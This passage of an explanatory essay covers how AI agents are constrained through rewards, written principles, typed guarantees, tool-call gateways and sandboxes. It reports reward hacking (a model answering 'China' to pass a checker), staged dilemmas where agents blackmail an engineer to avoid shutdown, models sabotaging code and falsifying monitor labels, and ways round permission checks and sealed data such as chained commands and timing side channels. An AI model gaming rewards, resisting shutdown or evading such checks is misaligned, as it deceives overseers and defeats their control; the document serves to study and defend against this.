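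*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rewards that checked only features such as word counts and quotation marks. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. When one task asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received full marks.

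Much larger models also give such answers. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required exactly five numbers in the reply. It answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check. Three language-model judges scored this reply 2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint.

### What the checker leaves out

Empty contracts and one-word answers have the same cause, which is that the check covers only part of what the developers wanted. Yoon and colleagues express the missing part mathematically. For a request x and a constraint c, Bayes' rule implies that the most probable answer y is the one that maximises

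```
log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)
```

The first term measures how well the answer satisfies the constraint, and the second measures how likely the answer is given the request alone. The checker rewards only the first term. The answer "China" satisfies the constraint perfectly but is a very unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of a novel.

A gap like this matters more in training than at run time. When an incomplete check guards a tool, most actions that pass are still sensible, because the model is usually trying to do the task. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, so if exploiting the gap is easier than completing the task, the model will probably learn to exploit it. Rewards for obeying prohibitions are especially easy to exploit. For example, if the shop rewarded its assistant for every conversation without a forbidden refund, an assistant that never paid refunds would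 get a perfect score.

### Adding the missing part to the reward

Lean4AgenticRL penalizes particular tricks, but such penalties work only against tricks the developers have thought of. A more general remedy is to also reward the rest of the task.

Goldstein and colleagues did this with tasks that ask for a document on a given topic. The reward covers constraints on form and the required content, and a language model judges the content. In training, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and the model produced no very short answers with high scores. The judge accepted 45 of 78 passages that people had rejected, and it accepted 68 when it saw the full document instead of only the relevant section.

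The trade-off was that the model barely improved at following formal constraints. Its score on the benchmark IFBench rose from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% after training on form alone. On AdvancedIF, which uses criteria written by experts, its score rose from 39.2% to 40.1%, while training on form alone lowered it to 37.4%.

To avoid using a judge, Yoon and colleagues first added a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned a high probability given the request alone, which is the second term in the formula. The model then exploited the reward in a new way, by repeating predictable phrases. Its answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus.

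The final method, CALIF, gives the bonus only when an answer's likelihood falls within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the request with the constraint, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer without the constraint. An answer below the range can still earn the ordinary reward for satisfying the constraint, but an answer above it earns nothing. With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.01, and the model satisfied the constraints on 28.8% of prompts. The improvement was only about a third of that from training on the constraints alone, but much of that larger improvement came from poor answers. Across five model configurations, when training on the constraints alone turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 points with CALIF.

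The researchers also tried a bonus based on a larger model's judgement. For Qwen3-4B, this produced higher-rated answers than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) but satisfied slightly fewer constraints (41.0% against 43.3%). The quality comparison is biased towards this bonus because the judge had the same instructions that the researchers used to rate the answers.

### Training on written principles

No formal check covers the shop's rule against humiliating replies, or much else that developers want from a model. They therefore also train models on principles written in ordinary language. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines compliance with such principles as a function:

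```
V : Specifications × Prompts × Answers → {0, 1}
```

The result is 1 if the answer is safe for that prompt under the written specifications. The prompt supplies the context, as the question does in `Safe q a`, but here a person or a language model has to judge whether the answer is safe.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model used a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then compared pairs of answers to provide the reward. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) broke each rule into simple statements about a reply, such as "the reply contains an apology". A language model graded the statements, and a program combined the grades into a score.

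OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) made the rules part of the model's reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a strong model receives a prompt and the relevant rules, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone, so it has to learn which rules apply to which requests. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) instead has the model reason about the rules for a particular situation when it answers, then revise its draft. With this approach, a shop could change its rules without retraining the model.

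In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose a framework that turns a written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into the cost function for constrained optimisation. Their main test was a simple text-based navigation game, which is much easier than judging whether a disclosure is private.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies which kinds of training on such principles work best, testing Anthropic's models in staged dilemmas such as one in which an agent could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer.

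Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. A model had rewritten the advice in these conversations to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

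### Why explanations reach further than examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for results like these. Examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with several principles, so a model may learn the wrong one. They trained one copy of a model on documents that based a set of cheese preferences on affordability, and a second copy on documents that based the same preferences on pro-American values. Both copies then learned from identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

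A formal check covers only the situations its predicates describe, whereas a model can apply a written reason to a situation nobody anticipated. If trained only on polite replies, the shop's assistant might learn just to avoid rude words. Documents explaining that no customer should feel stupid for asking a question might also discourage the polite but condescending remark about the power button.

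Li and colleagues also tested their method on staged dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles and then on examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A version of deliberative alignment reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. With many more examples, the second model did about equally well with either method.

When its principles were written as five bare rules, one of the models reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

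These rates come from particular tests, and developers keep finding failures elsewhere. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke misconduct in leading models from six developers, including its own (Anthropic, 2026). Published cases include models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor other AI systems. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI built for its own written principles.

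Training a model on principles doesn't remove the need for good rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm, but they don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. They say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

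## What a typed guarantee covers in a deployed system

Training changes which actions a model tends to propose, and a type limits which of those actions the surrounding software will carry out. To see where that limit applies, suppose Ana emails the shop, "You should have my camera back by now. Please refund it." The assistant reads the email, looks up order 17, tells the payment provider to refund her, and replies.

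### One request from start to finish

| Point in the request | What types and checks can ensure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's email arrives | the program labels it as untrusted text | whether it is true or contains planted instructions |
| The model works out what to do | nothing | which action it proposes, and why |
| The model calls `issue_refund` | the call has the right form and its conditions hold for the order record | whether Ana wanted this refund and the record is correct |
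| The payment provider pays | the shop sent a permitted instruction | what the provider's software does with it |
| The assistant replies | the email goes only to Ana, and a judge approved it | whether the text is true or kind |

The second row is empty because the guarantee doesn't rely on the model's weights. A proof about the surrounding software can cover every action the model could propose, so it still holds if the owner switches to another model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends this approach for commercial agents and advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

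Everything within the permitted range still depends on how the model behaves. Without breaking the refund rules, the assistant could ignore Ana's email, refund 1 euro, or tell her the money will arrive tomorrow when it takes a week.

### A proof about an agent framework

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. A framework is the code that passes a model's requests to tools. In the proof, the model is a Dafny method without a body:

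```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
  returns (action: Action)
  requires v.WF(c)
```

The `Action` type has four kinds of request. The method has no body, so the Dafny proof must hold for any `Action` the method might return. The proof establishes that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps.

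The rule that the framework must obey is a predicate on single steps. It can refer to the state before the step, the requested action, the resulting event and the state afterwards. For the shop, it could be:

```
if the event is refund(o, x), then in the state before it
    o.returned = true   and   o.refunded + x ≤ o.total
```

Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one that is easy to reason about and a detailed one that follows the actual code. Dafny first checks that the abstract version obeys the rule for every sequence of actions. It then checks three things about how the versions relate:

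1. They start in matching states.
2. From matching states, every step of the detailed version has a counterpart in the abstract version, with the same action, a matching event and matching states afterwards.
3. If the abstract step obeys the rule, so does the detailed one.

By induction, the detailed version obeys the rule at every step. A rejected request counts as a step with no outside effect, so the model can propose a forbidden refund any number of times without breaking the rule.

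Claude models wrote the specification and the proofs. A model that can read the code may simply describe what it does, which would make the specification useless as a check. Moon and Varshney therefore had the model write the required properties without access to the code. They also tested each specification by weakening the proof or adding a plausible mistake, and required Dafny to reject the altered version.

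Moon and Varshney ran this process on two agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. All four runs passed, but one contained a safety rule that checked nothing. The agent in that run retrieved documents, and the specification template had no field for its sensitive operation. With the code visible, the model left the nearest field unused, so a rule about every entry in that field was true only because there were no entries. The shop would have the same problem if it proved that every refund in a list was within the limit but never added refunds to the list. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule has something to apply to.

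The three properties are simple enough that a programmer could write a test for each in a few lines. The proof shows that no sequence of requests gets past those tests in the modelled code. It covers a framework with only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof about PocketFlow assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified code. If a developer adds a tool that opens its own network connection, the proof doesn't cover that connection. The permitted actions also have to be narrow, because if one of them runs any command the model writes, the proof still holds but no longer rules out much.

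Together, the components that must work correctly form the trusted base. For a typed version of the shop's assistant, they include:

| Component | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rules | They omit a case or express something the owner didn't mean |
| The compiler or proof checker | It accepts a program that it should reject |
| The library of tools | An operation has effects that its type doesn't mention |
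| The interpreter | It carries out a different action from the one checked |
| Labels and records | A secret has no label, or the warehouse scans the wrong parcel |
| External commands | A permitted program does more than the owner expects |
| Operating system and hardware | A flaw lets the agent's process bypass the checks |

The guarantee of TACIT, the Scala system with sealed data, depends on the compiler's tracking of capabilities, which is still an experimental feature of Scala. Agents have to write in a restricted form of the language that excludes features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could defeat this tracking. Library authors can exempt their own code from these restrictions by marking it `@assumeSafe`, and are then responsible for its safety. The reusable part of the library has about 1,000 lines, so a careful review is feasible.

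TACIT also relies on the local model that reads sealed text. The types ensure that this model has no tools, but they can't ensure that it retains nothing between requests, so the operator has to. Otherwise, after the model has read a sealed contract, the agent could send it an ordinary request and receive part of the contract in an unsealed answer.

Scala's types do not constrain an external program once an agent starts it. Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files could use it to run almost anything. The list of permitted commands is therefore not enough by itself. They also recommend a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can access.

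Timing can reveal secrets even when every component works as intended. Suppose `key` is a sealed access key:

```
key.map(k => if firstBit(k) == 1 then slowCopy(k) else k)
```

Suppose a function checks the first bit of a secret key and runs a slower calculation for one value than for the other. The compiler accepts the function because both branches only calculate a value. The result stays sealed, but an agent that can measure the program's running time learns the bit. Repeating this for each bit would reveal a 128-bit key in 128 measurements, if the timings were reliable. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude timing from their guarantee. They also exclude wrong answers, since the types prevent unauthorised actions but not mistakes in the agent's reasoning.

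### Amazon's rules for tool calls

Amazon sells a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway compares each call with rules written in Cedar and blocks any call that no rule permits. It can't control calls that bypass it, and the same would be true of PocketFlow.

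The service derives types from the tools' descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool has a typed input structure, and every rule must fit it. If a rule refers to a field that the tool doesn't have, the service rejects the rule before any agent runs. The policy comparison that AutoCedar relies on also helps when an owner edits a rule. In one of AWS's examples, the analysis shows that a change to a discount rule permits more orders than before, even though the change looks like an extra restriction.

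A rule can use the caller's verified identity, the current time and the arguments of the tool call, but the model supplies the arguments. This matters for the shop's limit on refunds. If the tool took the order total as an argument, the rule could be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= context.input.order_total };
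```

If the model gave 1,000 euros as the total for Ana's camera, Cedar would allow a refund of 900. In the Lean version, the total came from an `Order` that only `get_order` could produce. One of AWS's own examples has the same weakness as the Cedar version. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the call's arguments.

Even short rules can differ slightly from the text they are meant to express. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets a limit of "$500 or less" in words, but the Cedar rule below it requires `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Cedar's tools can't detect this, because the rule is consistent with either limit.

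In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. Adapting an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the shop could write:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource )
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"get_order"::response {
    input.order:     context.input.order,
    output.returned: true
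  }
};
```

This rule permits a refund only if the assistant looked up the same order within the past hour and the record showed that the parcel had arrived. The delivery status now comes from the shop's database, not the model. But if a second lookup shows that the warehouse has corrected a mistaken delivery record, the first lookup still satisfies the rule.

Limits on totals need similar care. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on total transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all three go through because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. If the rule adds up requests instead, the gateway blocks the third.

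The history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. If the shop's software starts a new session for each conversation, a budget of 1,000 euros applies to each conversation separately. A budget for the whole shop would need a total in the shop's own database.

InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules about history, which is one reason AWS made Dogwood a separate language. An owner can still enforce such a rule on every call, but can't use those tools to find contradictions in it beforehand.

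Some conditions in these rules depend on learned judges. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a Dogwood rule can use a score from a separate service, such as the likelihood that a text is an attack. The gateway applies the threshold consistently, but the score can be wrong, as can the judge behind `Approved`.

AWS's newest service, Greenlight, helps organisations write rules for their AI agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the preview version, in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its permitted access. Before approving a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Delta Air Lines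 plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow the airline's policies.

### Permission rules in coding agents

Coding agents are harder to restrict because much of their work is running commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes two layers of protection in systems such as Claude Code. One checks each command against text patterns or asks the user for approval, and the other is a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

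In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code's pattern matching let some forbidden commands through. When several commands were joined into one line, the software checked only the first against the forbidden list. Even with that fault fixed, the rules would still match the text of a command rather than its effect, which is what users care about. For instance, a user may want to keep a file private, but an agent can read it in many ways, including with a short Python program that contains none of the forbidden commands.

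ELBA, the Haskell system from the same paper, attaches the permission to the file's location instead. Its functions for reading and writing files require a value of type `Path` rather than a location in plain text, and the agent can get a `Path` only by starting from a folder it has received and choosing something inside it. ELBA also follows any links at run time and rejects a path that leads outside the folder. This check applies to all file access by any program the agent writes.

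AWS has released Rex, a related system for scripts. Its scripting language has no built-in access to the computer, so a script can act only through operations that Rex provides, and a Cedar rule must permit each one. This avoids having to guess what a command will do from its text.

A sandbox also works regardless of how the agent phrases a command, because the operating system blocks the access itself. But an ordinary sandbox typically allows a fixed set of folders and network addresses for the whole process, so it can't express a rule like the shop's refund limit. Sandboxes can also have flaws. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel fault that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they shouldn't have. They recommend combining a sandbox with a verified framework, so that one can limit the damage if the other fails.

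### General conduct

Developers specify a model's general conduct very differently. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026), the document is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries but removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it expects more capable models to need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

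With this approach, if Ana mentions she is returning the camera because her husband has died, a model with good judgement will change the tone of its reply, even though no field in the order record requires it. But nothing outside the model enforces this judgement, so OpenAI has to train the model to follow the document and then test whether it does.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A gateway could have blocked some of the unauthorised actions, at least for customers who had written suitable rules, but it could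 not have made the model's answers honest.

### Levels of specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare these approaches. It proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

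They rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The paper is older than most of the systems in the right-hand column, so their placement is approximate:

| Level | Kind of specification | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | an agent with unrestricted access to a computer |
| 1 | people judge the system by intuition | staff who read the assistant's replies |
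| 2 | ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | the Model Spec; a language model that looks for humiliating emails |
| 3 | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | TACIT's types; Agent-C's rules; a refund limit in Cedar |
| 4 | formal rules with learned components | PL-Guard; a Dogwood rule that uses a safety score |
| 5 | formal rules written by AI, with every part checked by people | AutoCedar with human reviewers; Greenlight, if staff check every rule |
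| 6 | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | none of the systems described here |
| 7 | everything people might want, in every context | none |

The proof about PocketFlow falls between levels 3 and 5. The properties it covers are limited, and models wrote much of the specification, but the checks on it were mostly automatic.

The scale combines how people produce a specification with how much it covers, although the two can vary separately. If a model writes the refund limit and the owner checks it, the rule moves from level 3 to level 5, but it still only limits refunds. The Model Spec is at level 2, although it covers far more situations than any of the formal rules in the table.

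### The dispute over formal guarantees

The case for formal guarantees starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results are also weak evidence of how a system will behave in other conditions, and a system might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety failures are harder to define than bridge collapses, and some users deliberately look for weaknesses in AI systems.

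AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, makes a similar argument for Greenlight in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He says an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time (the exact figure is 37%). He concludes that companies need mathematical proof that an agent can't break its rules. But such a proof doesn't remove most of the errors he counts. An agent that refunds Ana's kettle instead of her camera breaks no rule, and blocking a forbidden step doesn't complete the task.

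His colleague Shawn Bice is more cautious. In a Czech report by Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he says a proof covers only the rules and system that an organisation has specified and modelled, and calls Greenlight one tool among several. One of his examples is a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A gateway could enforce part of this rule by blocking a cancellation until the passenger has another booking, but it couldn't find the passenger a seat if the agent stopped working or every flight was full.

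Sceptics of the broader programme object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

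```
(1 − ε)^n
```

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%, as in Garman's example. The reply is correct, but it means guarantees for long tasks need extremely accurate world models.

They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could inspect such a model, and they acknowledge that more accurate models of human behaviour may be harder to understand. Finally, they argue that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, although a proof may also give people more confidence than its assumptions justify.

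Another objection is that nobody can write an adequate specification of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about their life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler specification can fail once a capable system optimises for it, as happened when a model answered a request for a whole chapter with the word "China". Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifying harm is difficult, but reply that most other approaches also have to define what a system should aim for, and that AI can help people write and criticise specifications. Still, trained judgement can at least use examples and explanations where nobody has a definition.

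They also suggest specifying a whole system's behaviour when its parts are too hard to specify. Engineers can require that a car not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising one. Similarly, the shop's refund rules limit what a misunderstanding of Ana's email can cost, without defining what it means to understand the email.

The effort needed to write proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that year that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries in October 2026 support that hope for ordinary code, but they provide less evidence about proofs that depend on a model of human behaviour or the economy.

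Much of this dispute doesn't affect narrow rules about tool calls. Without a world model, a verifier can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs but not what happens afterwards, which is enough for a refund limit. Dalrymple and colleagues list other guarantees they consider achievable, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. The synthesiser would need a list of forbidden sequences, which experts can write and revise. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a model of what each person does with the advice.
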